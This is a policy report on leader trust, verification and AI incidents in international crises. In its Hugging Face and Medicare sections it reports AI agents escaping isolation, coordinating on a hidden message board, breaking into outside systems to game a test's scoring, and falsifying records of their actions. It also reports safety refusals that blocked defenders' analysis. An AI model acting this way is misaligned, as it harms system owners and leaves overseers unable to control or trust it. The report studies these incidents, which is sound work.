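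Governments cannot use the studies to estimate how likely a real war is, or to judge which model would be safest in one. In none of the language-model studies did a person read a model's recommendation and then decide, so they do not show whether leaders would catch a reckless suggestion or accept it through automation bias. Nobody has yet published a game of the kind of crisis that governments are now most likely to face, in which several governments, with human leaders and different AI advisers, respond to one another over many days.

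## Why is trust between two leaders not enough when many parties are involved?

Unlike the players in these simulations, real leaders have often met before a crisis and have some idea of whether to believe each other. This matters most when an act has more than one explanation. For example, a government that moves its missile launchers out of their garages may be preparing an attack, protecting the launchers from one, or holding an unannounced exercise.

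Suppose a government that is about to attack moves its launchers 90 per cent of the time, and one that is only nervous moves them 30 per cent of the time. A photograph of moving launchers then triples the odds of an attack. A leader who trusts the other side and initially puts the chance of attack at 1 per cent raises it to about 3 per cent after seeing the photograph. A leader who starts at 25 per cent raises it to 50 per cent after seeing the same photograph, well above the 30 per cent level at which a government with vulnerable weapons might strike first. The trusting leader is better off only if the trust is justified, because a low starting estimate also makes real preparations look harmless.

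### How Reagan and Gorbachev came to trust each other

Nicholas Wheeler studies how trust forms between enemy leaders. In *Trust or verification?*, Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) treat a leader's willingness to accept vulnerability as the test of trust. A leader who trusts an opponent gives them a chance to do harm and judges that they won't take it. That judgement combines two beliefs, which Wheeler calls "authenticity" (the other leader means no harm) and "capacity" (the other leader can deliver what they promise).

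The process depends on what Wheeler and Ken Booth call "security dilemma sensibility". In a security dilemma, two states arm out of fear, and each takes the other's weapons as proof of hostility. A leader with this sensibility understands that the opponent may be acting out of fear, which the leader's own actions may have caused. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from March 1985, accepted that Soviet forces in Europe gave the West good reason to be afraid. He told colleagues that the Americans would never agree to a proposal that weakened their security.

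President Ronald Reagan expected little from Mikhail Gorbachev at first, and wrote that he was "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals". Reagan's officials had accused Moscow of cheating on arms treaties, and some of them assumed that apparent compliance hid cheating. On that assumption, no Soviet action could count as evidence of good faith.

Reagan and Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, where they promised not to seek military superiority. Two months later Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, but Washington rejected the idea. During talks in Stockholm in 1986 on military transparency in Europe, he took the risk of telling his negotiator to accept inspections on Soviet soil, although the general staff, the defence ministry and the KGB objected. The chief of the general staff repeatedly accused the negotiator of treason.

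At Reykjavik that October, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish all their nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Reagan would not limit work on his planned missile shield. Yet Gorbachev came home believing that Reagan himself wanted peace, whatever the hawks in Washington wanted. In 1987 he made large concessions on intermediate-range missiles. He stopped requiring limits on the missile shield as a condition of an agreement on them, accepted inspections of missile factories and stores, and offered to remove the missiles from Asia as well as Europe. In December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished the whole class.

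Reagan made few concessions of equal size in return, but he did not exploit the ones Moscow made. Abraham Sofaer, a legal adviser at the State Department, later described three rules the administration followed. It would not try to undermine the Soviet system, would keep negotiating on arms despite other disputes, and would not gloat when Moscow gave way. Leaders can concede more easily if nobody makes them look beaten. Private assurances help for the same reason, as Kennedy's promise about the missiles in Turkey did in 1962.

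Gorbachev still doubted that Reagan could get a treaty ratified. By 1987 Reagan's party had lost control of the Senate, and he was caught up in a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran. If Reagan had failed, Gorbachev would have had nothing to show Soviet hardliners for his concessions.

The evidence from this case has two weaknesses. First, some of it comes from memoirs, which can make events look better than they seemed at the time. Gorbachev later called an April 1987 meeting with the American secretary of state, George Shultz, a "milestone", but just after it he told the Soviet leadership that Shultz had disappointed him. Second, the two leaders built their trust over two years of arms talks, and no crisis like that of 1962 ever tested it.

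### What two leaders cannot promise

In *Trusting Enemies*, Wheeler argues that repeated meetings can create a bond strong enough for leaders to stop calculating the risk of betrayal, but only one of his three cases is a success. Three other scholars discuss the book, and Wheeler replies, in *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019). In one of the failures, the prime ministers of India and Pakistan, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore in February 1999 and came to trust each other's intentions. Within months, Pakistani soldiers who had crossed the dividing line in Kashmir were fighting Indian troops near Kargil. Historians dispute how much Sharif knew. Vajpayee may have judged Sharif correctly but misjudged what Pakistan would do, because its army had its own plans.

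Keren Yarhi-Milo points out in the roundtable that Wheeler has no theory of how trust spreads from leaders to officials, armies and the public. That gap is much wider in a crisis with many parties. Two leaders have to make only two judgements of one another, while six have to make 30, and each judgement covers both intentions and capacity. Reagan and Gorbachev met three times from Geneva to the signing of the treaty. For the same contact, the 15 pairs among six leaders would need 45 meetings.

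Leaders also leave office. If each has a one-in-five chance of losing power in any year, the chance that all of them are still in power two years later is 41 per cent for two leaders and 7 per cent for six. Their successors can read the records of past meetings, but they won't have the same friendship with the other leaders.

A concession that builds trust with a rival may harm an ally. After meeting the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, in Singapore in June 2018, President Trump suspended military exercises with South Korea, which he called "very provocative". Wheeler considers this a plausible example of security dilemma sensibility, since North Korean leaders had long seen the exercises as a threat. But Trump had not consulted South Korea, Japan or even the Pentagon. After Reykjavik, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was similarly horrified that Reagan had nearly bargained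 away the weapons on which European defence relied, and she flew to see him at Camp David the next month.

Two leaders also cannot bind anyone else. China never joined the INF Treaty and built large numbers of the missiles the treaty banned for Washington and Moscow. When the United States left the treaty in 2019, it accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, and American officials complained that China was free to build missiles that the United States could not.

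### When software acts for a leader

In October 1962 Kennedy had to guess whether Khrushchev had ordered the attack on the U-2 over Cuba. AI adds to the possible explanations for such an act. If one state's armed drone fired on another's patrol boat, the head of government might have ordered the attack, or the drone might have followed a setting, such as a rule officers chose months earlier about how close a boat could come. Its software might also have mistaken the boat for something else, or a third party might have tampered with the drone. The boat's crew would see the same thing in every case. The head of government could telephone to explain, but might not know the cause until engineers had read the logs.

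AI can make intentions harder to read from words as well as from actions. Kennedy's advisers thought Khrushchev had written his long, emotional letter of 26 October himself, and that colleagues had helped write the stiffer one that followed. This suggested that the first offer was his own. If a language model had given both letters the same smooth tone, the advisers would have lost that clue. Wheeler's theory relies heavily on what people learn from each other's faces and manner, and a message drafted by software conveys very little of either.

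An AI system that only recommends actions can mislead an opponent too. If it offers three options that are all harsher than anything a cautious president would have thought of alone, the president may pick the mildest. A foreign leader who knew the president well would be surprised, and might conclude that the president had changed. The Pentagon's haste to adopt new models adds to the problem, because what an opponent learns about American behaviour may be out of date within months.

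Trusting a leader is different from trusting that leader's control of a system, and personal meetings help mainly with the first. Gorbachev could form an opinion of Reagan by meeting him, but he could not have learned from their conversations how well the United States had tested a drone. Wheeler developed his idea of capacity with unreliable domestic politics in mind, but it applies equally well to unreliable machines.

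Commanders who insist that people always decide what to shoot are reassuring in peacetime, but they also make it harder for their government to explain an accident. If rivals believe that a person approves every shot, they will assume that somebody ordered a shot that was fired by mistake. If they believe instead that the government's control is loose, they may forgive one shot but doubt any promise that there won't be another.

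A leader who blames an attack on a fault also has to prove it, because a leader who had ordered the attack might give the same excuse. Grounding every drone of that type, or handing over the logs, would be more convincing than a phone call, since a government planning more attacks would be reluctant to do either. Both steps are easier with one rival than with several. If Washington grounded its drones to reassure Beijing, it would be weaker against Moscow, and anyone who obtained logs detailed enough to satisfy Chinese engineers could learn how the drone recognises its targets.

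Wheeler and Williams recommend developing security dilemma sensibility before a crisis and using communication to reassure opponents instead of pressing them. A government applying this to AI would ask in advance how an automatic response will look to its opponents. It would also tell them something about when to expect one, although a government that explains too much shows them how to get round its defences.

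### The end of New START

For a decade, American and Russian officers had a routine way to tell innocent movements from threatening ones. New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It also let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and required both to exchange data every six months and report when missiles and bombers moved or changed status. They carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged about 25,000 notices. An American analyst who noticed a Russian missile leaving its base could check whether Moscow had reported the move.

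Most of this stopped before the treaty expired in February 2026. The two governments halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation, and the data exchange ended soon afterwards. Both governments said they would still observe the limits. When the treaty expired, those limits and any legal duty to restart the inspections ended.

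With the notices and inspections gone, an analyst has less reason to assume that a missile on the move is going for maintenance, and so enters a crisis with a higher estimate of the threat. China never took part in these exchanges, so American and Chinese officers have no comparable record to draw on.

### Three leaders in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, in southern China, the first time that the leaders of the three countries had sat down together. The meeting lasted about an hour and a half. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of what they agreed, which has four points:

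1. The three countries committed to reforming the United Nations so that it can respond better to global challenges.
2. They plan to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products.
3. The leaders declared that state consent and the immunity of state officials are of paramount importance, and that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction.
4. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

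Even this short text exists in different versions. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) names Trump first and Xi last, while the Chinese version names Xi first and Trump last. Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026) identifies this as the key difference between them.

Ozimek also traces the sentence about nuclear war to Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and to the statement he and Gorbachev issued in Geneva. Gorbachev followed the Geneva statement with risky concessions. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated the sentence in January 2022. The next month, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert. Leaders can repeat the sentence without giving anything up, so the words alone give other governments little reason to trust them.

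The promised dialogue has no timetable. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that the leaders agreed to no arms reductions and that the declaration did not mention Ukraine or Iran. China still wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts limits on its own smaller arsenal.

Xi made the proposal most relevant to a crisis. TASS's *China, Russia, and the US should maintain regular high-level exchanges* reports that he called for "mechanisms for crisis communication and crisis prevention" among the three powers and warned that without communication, minor frictions could grow into major conflicts. The declaration contains no such mechanism. Global Times' *China, Russia, US hold groundbreaking summit in South China’s Shenzhen* (2026) reports that he also urged the three to communicate in advance on sensitive issues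 and to try to see things from one another's perspective. That is close to security dilemma sensibility, although he also warned against challenging one another's red lines.

AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* reports that Trump has long believed personal connections give him a diplomatic edge, but Xi and Putin are closer to each other than either is to him. At a summit in May, Xi credited "political mutual trust" for the state of relations between China and Russia. Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit* (2026) reports that their joint declaration accused the United States and Israel of breaking international law by attacking Iran. Trust between Xi and Putin may prevent a crisis on their own border, but to Washington it looks partly like an alignment against the United States.

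### The governments outside the room

Before the summit, American officials told reporters that it would not cover the war in Ukraine. Trump then said that the three would talk about "my favorite subject, Ukraine". *U.S. allies on edge as Trump heads to summit* (Ravid, 2026) describes the alarm such uncertainty caused. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, publicly asked Washington for "No surprises, please." Japanese officials privately worried about the message the summit might send on Taiwan. Some diplomats talked of "Yalta II", after the 1945 conference at which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union shaped post-war Europe.

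American envoys planned to meet Ukrainian and European officials in Berlin on the day of the summit, a sensible way to limit the damage. They could also pass on the White House's assurance that Putin had agreed to let European representatives join the negotiations over Ukraine, but Putin's foreign policy adviser, Yuri Ushakov, said there was no such agreement. The Europeans therefore had to decide how much to rely on the American account of a promise that Russia denied making.

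Taiwan faced much the same problem. Trump and Xi met separately that day, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Trump told Xi the United States "does not support Taiwan independence". Kang notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that the White House had not published its own account when the report appeared. Earlier American governments had used the same words, so Trump may have conceded nothing, but officials in Taipei had only Beijing's version of a private conversation about Taiwan's future.

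Evan Feigenbaum, a former American diplomat, thinks the Yalta comparison is wrong. In the Hindustan Times article *India watches as Trump, Putin and Xi sit down for landmark trilateral*, he said there was "not a shred of evidence" that Washington was prepared to give up Asia to Chinese dominance. The same article quotes a former American official on how far apart the three countries remain. The United States helps Ukraine fight Russia, China sells Russia goods that sustain its war, and China and Russia both support Iran. This evidence suggests that the fear of a grand bargain is exaggerated. Allies may still act on that fear, for example by considering nuclear weapons of their own, because they can't know what the leaders said in private.

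### Interests and verification

Many scholars doubt that personal trust explains much. Wheeler's *Trust as a Path to De-Escalation and Frame-Breaking in International Politics* quotes the American theorist John Mearsheimer: "There is little room for trust among states". Mearsheimer argues that all states have to compete for security because no world government exists to protect a state that trusts the wrong neighbour. If he is right, leaders reach agreements when their interests overlap and keep them when cheating would be found out.

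The end of the Cold War fits this account fairly well. The Soviet economy was failing, and any Soviet leader might have had to make concessions. Wheeler and colleagues accept that this weakness made Gorbachev's policy possible, but argue that his main competitors for the leadership in 1985 would probably have continued the confrontation. This is persuasive about Gorbachev's importance but less so about the importance of his trust in Reagan, because his ideas about common security may have led him to take similar risks with a different president.

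President Anwar Sadat of Egypt and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely, but after hard bargaining and much American help they reached a peace treaty in 1979 that has lasted. Trump said of Kim in 2018, "I do trust him", but their second meeting ended without an agreement, and Kim tested a short-range missile a few months later. Wheeler answers in the roundtable with Jervis and colleagues that Trump, Kim or both may have been faking the bond. That may be true, but it makes the theory harder to use, because a leader in a crisis can't tell real warmth from fake.

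Verification cannot fully replace trust, because someone has to agree to it first. Gorbachev's generals thought it was dangerous to let American inspectors into Soviet bases, and he overruled them partly because he believed Reagan would not abuse the access. The inspections then reassured officials in both capitals who trusted neither leader. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that trust and verification depend on each other, which seems right for this case.

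For lasting agreements among many governments, interests and verification probably matter more than friendship. Allies, generals and the next president can all read an inspector's report, but they can't share one leader's impression from a private meeting. In a crisis there is no time to send inspectors, so leaders have to rely on what they already believe. A long record of inspections can make them start out thinking an attack is less likely, just as personal trust can. Kennedy and Khrushchev had met only once, in Vienna in 1961, and the meeting had gone badly. They could settle the crisis over Cuba partly because American aircraft could photograph the Soviet missiles leaving. But Khrushchev had to rely on Robert Kennedy's word that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey.

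AI makes verification both more necessary and more difficult. An inspector can count the warheads on a missile and expect the number to be the same the next day. But an officer can change a drone's rules for opening fire an hour after the inspector leaves, and a foreign government would then have to rely on the word of the other country's leader, who may not understand the software.

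## Who is in charge when companies and AI agents are part of the crisis?

A head of government who has to explain what software did will need help from the company that built it. Companies now run much of what governments depend on in a crisis, including the language models that staffs consult, the networks that carry their messages and many of the satellites that photograph troops. Because a company monitors its own systems, it may learn of an incident, or its cause, before any government does. It can also cut off a service that an army is using, and so affect a war it isn't fighting in.

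### Satellite service in Ukraine

Since early 2022 Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, had ordered staff to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, while Ukrainian troops were trying to retake the Kherson region. Its sources said soldiers lost contact with one another, drones lost their connection and an attempt to surround Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk has acknowledged refusing a Ukrainian request to switch on the service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones.

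Musk reportedly feared that a Ukrainian breakthrough would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. This was a reasonable fear, and Western governments shared it. But if Reuters is right, one businessman acted on it during a battle, and the Ukrainian commanders who lost their communications did not know why. Russian officers who noticed the outage could have thought Washington was restraining Ukraine. The Pentagon had little formal say over the service in Ukraine until it signed its own contract for it in June 2023.

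### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Musk knew what he had decided, but for more than a week nobody at OpenAI realised what its agents had done.

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, with reduced safeguards so that it could measure what the models could do. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that agents in earlier training runs had already left notes for one another in May and found a way onto the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, but the new agents soon found another way to communicate. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July.

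Hugging Face noticed the attack and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. Its staff first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading AI models from other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. A government agency that relied on the same commercial services could face the same refusal during a crisis, possibly one with China.

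On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had reported the matter to law enforcement. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether it was affected, apparently without suspecting its own agents. Over the following weekend OpenAI staff found signs in their logs that agents had escaped. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to help cancel stolen login details, learned that it had already done so, and only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same event. OpenAI went public the next day. Reuters, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, carried by The Straits Times, instead dates the first contact to about 20 July and adds that Hugging Face had called the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) before OpenAI got in touch.

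It therefore took nine days from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face to establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible, although both companies wanted to know and neither had a reason to suspect the other of hostility. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, vouched for OpenAI, saying "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent," according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

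### What the investigators found

It took until 26 August to establish what the agents had done, when OpenAI published a technical report and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a separate investigation with Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

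No person or single agent ordered the attack. One agent set up the board, another found login details exposed on the internet, and a third became an important coordinator once the attack was under way. The agent that had organised much of the earlier cheating sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Others passed work on, asked for volunteers and agreed rules to avoid interfering with each other. An intelligence service that saw only the results would probably conclude that a large, disciplined team was responsible, and would look for its commander.

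Wijk and colleagues acknowledge limits to their investigation. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, and did not examine the earlier incidents, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They depended on transcripts that OpenAI supplied, and in about 7 per cent of those they evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. The falsifications were small and intended to fool the test's automatic scorer. But a transcript is the best evidence that nobody gave an order, and the falsifications show that an honest company could hand over an inaccurate one.

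Accounts already disagree about whether the agents considered the attack unethical. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised it as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that none of them considered their activities unethical. A foreign government trying to judge intent from public sources could read either version.

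### An email to a public mailbox

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-security and electronic intelligence agency, published a notice about the case (2026). The agency did not know that another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier.

OpenAI had asked that agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it could not find the figures, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June Canberra time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI found the incident only when it searched back through billions of test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government released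 to parliament.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing its public address for reporting security weaknesses. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and called the delay unacceptable.

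OpenAI's first explanation was also partly wrong. Its email reported no evidence that the model had obtained login credentials. In a statement on 29 September, partly reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. It also described activity on three other Australian sites, mostly involving information that was already public, and apologised. The correction probably reflects further investigation rather than an attempt to mislead, and Australia treated it that way. A rival government might have concluded that OpenAI, or Washington, had lied.

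### The same agents in a Chinese network

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2026, Christopher LaRoche asked how China or the United States would have convinced the other that it meant no attack if agents like these had entered sensitive systems in either country. Alpert, in *US v China*, also worries about hostile acts "without a political decision behind them", and notes that news of the Australian breach broke during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

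Suppose China is holding naval exercises around Taiwan and American ships are on their way. On a Friday night, AI agents that an American company is testing enter a network that schedules fuel for the Chinese navy. They are looking for statistics to help them answer a test question.

In the first hour, Chinese defenders see hundreds of intruders opening files and dividing up the work. A fuel network is a natural target for an enemy preparing to fight, so the defenders disconnect part of it. When the navy's commanders learn that they may soon have trouble supplying their ships, they raise the fleet's alert level.

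By the third hour, analysts have correctly traced the intruders to computers rented by an American AI company. This makes matters worse, because the Pentagon uses models from the same few companies and Beijing has no reason to see these companies as separate from the state. Meanwhile an American admiral who doesn't know about the break-in sees the Chinese fleet go on alert and thinks it is preparing to attack.

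Around the fourth hour, Beijing demands an explanation. The White House asks its intelligence agencies and cyber forces whether they were responsible. Very few officials know about every secret operation, so it takes a while to confirm that they were not. Washington then denies responsibility, but it would do the same if it were guilty, so the denial gives Beijing little evidence either way.

In the sixth hour, officials start phoning AI companies. Each company has to search its own records, and OpenAI's experience in July suggests that this could take days. OpenAI now says that its monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff at once, so we assume that the company in this scenario finds the agents by the twelfth hour. It stops them within a minute. Beijing sees the intrusion end a few hours after its complaint to Washington, which is also what would happen if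 Washington had been directing it.

By the second day, the company can list every file its agents opened, and Chinese engineers can compare the list with their own logs. A match would prove whose agents broke in, much as the stolen login details did in the Hugging Face case, but not whether anyone ordered the break-in. To judge that, Beijing would need the agents' instructions and transcripts, which it might suspect were forged. The company might also hesitate to show a rival how its unreleased model works.

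A rough calculation shows how little a denial helps. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the break-in was deliberate. If an innocent government would certainly deny it and a guilty one would deny it 95 per cent of the time, Washington's denial lowers that chance only to 79 per cent. Inviting outside investigators to examine the company's records would help much more. If an innocent government would do this 60 per cent of the time and a guilty one only 10 per cent, the invitation lowers the chance from 80 to 40 per cent. However, Washington can make this offer only once it knows which company was involved, and by then the two fleets may have met.

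The same thing could happen in reverse. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment during cyber-security testing. If Chinese AI agents reached an American power company, officials in Washington would remember that the American AI company Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group in 2025 of using its model to run a largely automated spying campaign. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* treats that campaign as the start of a new era in cyberattacks. Each deliberate operation of this kind makes it harder to believe that a later intrusion was an accident.

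There are reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Armed forces usually keep their most sensitive systems off the public internet, whereas the Australian portal was open to the public. Governments also break into one another's networks constantly without going to war, so in a quiet month Beijing would probably treat the intrusion as ordinary spying. But even in peacetime, people can disbelieve a complete and truthful account. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes people who dismissed the Hugging Face attack as a marketing stunt, even though admitting to it had embarrassed OpenAI.

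### Legal deadlines and crisis time

Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Crises and the AI incidents of 2026 unfolded at very different speeds.

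| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops a job's model output after an order to halt | 35 seconds |
| An intercontinental missile reaches its target | About half an hour |
| Services Australia opens OpenAI's email | About 36 hours |
| New York's reporting deadline | 72 hours |
| India and Pakistan fight in May 2025, from first strike to truce | About 88 hours |
| OpenAI recognises its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in | 9 days |
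| The Cuban missile crisis runs from Kennedy's first meeting to Khrushchev's acceptance | 12 days |
| California's ordinary reporting deadline | 15 days |
| OpenAI tells Australia about the June break-in | 84 days |

If AI agents had helped cause the fighting between India and Pakistan, a company that learned of this at the first strike and took the full 72 hours allowed for reporting would have reported it at about 1 a.m. on 10 May, shortly before Indian missiles hit the air base near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. Under California's rules, it could have waited until the second half of May.

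The legal reporting deadlines also start only when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI went public a day after it recognised its role at Hugging Face, so a 72-hour rule would have made no difference. It would have mattered in the Australian Medicare case, where the company waited 29 days after recording the breach. But neither American law would be likely to have applied. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the Medicare breach harmed no patient. Both laws also direct reports to a state agency, which would still have to alert Washington.

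OpenAI gave the 35-second figure in November 2026, for a central system that can halt any job. That is fast enough for most purposes, but not for an exchange between automated defences. In the model with four actors and one round a second, the exchange would grow almost 600-fold in 35 seconds. A bigger weakness is that somebody has to know there is something to halt. In July OpenAI took nine days to find out, and a faster switch would not have helped.

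These deadlines exist so that regulators can learn from accidents, not to help manage armed crises, and a report written in 15 days may be more accurate than one written in 15 hours. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. An armed crisis requires an earlier, rougher report, perhaps a call within the hour saying that a company's agents may have entered a foreign system and that the company has stopped them.

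### Who should lead?

A president's national security staff is the obvious choice. It alone can see the military movements, the diplomacy and the secret operations together, and it can ask an admiral to wait. George's principle of control from the top also requires putting it in charge. But the staff knows least about the software, and in Australia it was the last to hear. The logs of several hundred agents would add to the overload that Slovic and Lin warn of. An opponent would also trust the staff's assurances least, because it oversees agencies that do attack foreign networks. Officials are used to secrecy and may make this worse by classifying the records that would clear them.

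A regulator could be more believable if it had its own access to the company's records before anything went wrong. Australia is moving in this direction. In November 2026 the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator and require frontier developers to report incidents promptly. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a parliamentary committee wants evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access". The committee also wants limits on using companies' disclosures to punish them, which should encourage them to speak up early. But a regulator has no authority over warships or outside its own country, and it cannot see the wider crisis. Beijing would probably regard an American regulator as just another part of the American government.

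The company can act fastest and understands the system best, so it should not need permission to stop its own agents. But there are strong objections to letting it lead beyond that. OpenAI was preparing for a possible stock-market listing when it lost control of its agents, so it had a financial reason to make the incident look small. It also chose most of the period that outside investigators examined, asking them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Companies also answer to parliaments on their own terms. The chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, faced the Australian inquiry in Altman's absence (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

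A company can also upset diplomacy it knows nothing about by making a public statement. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. In a crisis between armed states, the timing of such an announcement could matter a great deal, as the secrecy of Kennedy's promise about the missiles in Turkey did.

It is probably best to divide the work. The company would stop the agents, preserve the records and call one national office that answers at any hour. The national security staff would run the crisis, and investigators who already had access would establish the facts. Even then, it may be unclear which country is in charge. A company's agents may run on servers in a second country and break into a network in a third, and each of the three governments could claim authority. Dividing the work this way also gives the company an excuse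 to tell its own government and leave the victim waiting. In the Taiwan example, Washington would know the truth for hours while Beijing went on preparing for an attack.

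## Which arrangements could keep such a crisis under control?

Washington could use those hours to tell Beijing what it suspects, if someone in Beijing answers and believes the caller. Governments have been setting up hotlines for such calls since 1963. They have also tried promises, codes of conduct and stricter procedures of their own. Most of these arrangements include only two governments, so it matters who else could join, as well as what each arrangement does and how well it worked in a real crisis.

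### Lines that somebody has to answer

A crisis channel is a communication link that governments agree on in advance for use in a crisis. The best-known one is the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up in June 1963 because messages had been delayed during the Cuban missile crisis. It opened on 30 August and used teleprinters, not the red telephone shown in films. Each government typed in its own language and the other translated, which avoided misheard words and gave leaders a little time to think before replying.

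The first serious test of the hotline between Washington and Moscow involved a third party. During the war of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 people aboard. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. An American carrier sent aircraft towards the *Liberty*, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why. Soviet commanders nearby might otherwise have thought the aircraft were attacking Egypt.

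Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing into Syria. Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast, and a ceasefire took hold that day. A threat stated plainly by a known sender is probably safer than one an opponent has to infer from ship movements, but the hotline did not by itself make leaders gentler. It also left out Israel, Egypt and Syria, so each superpower had to speak for friends it only partly controlled. The similar links Moscow opened with Paris and London in the 1960s also joined only two capitals each.

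The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, work every day, whereas leaders rarely use a hotline. Duty officers in the State Department and the Russian defence ministry send each other notices of missile launches and other military activity, on fixed forms that leave little to translate. The centres carried the notices that New START required. An officer who received a familiar form the day before a missile test is unlikely to mistake the test for an attack, and staff soon notice a fault in a link they use daily.

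In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres for cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Russia about its interference in the American election, which Moscow denied. This cyber link is the closest precedent for a line about AI incidents, and the 2016 warning shows that a message can get through without the two sides agreeing on who was responsible. The American centre also exchanges military notices with dozens of other governments, mostly in Europe, so daily notification already extends beyond two parties.

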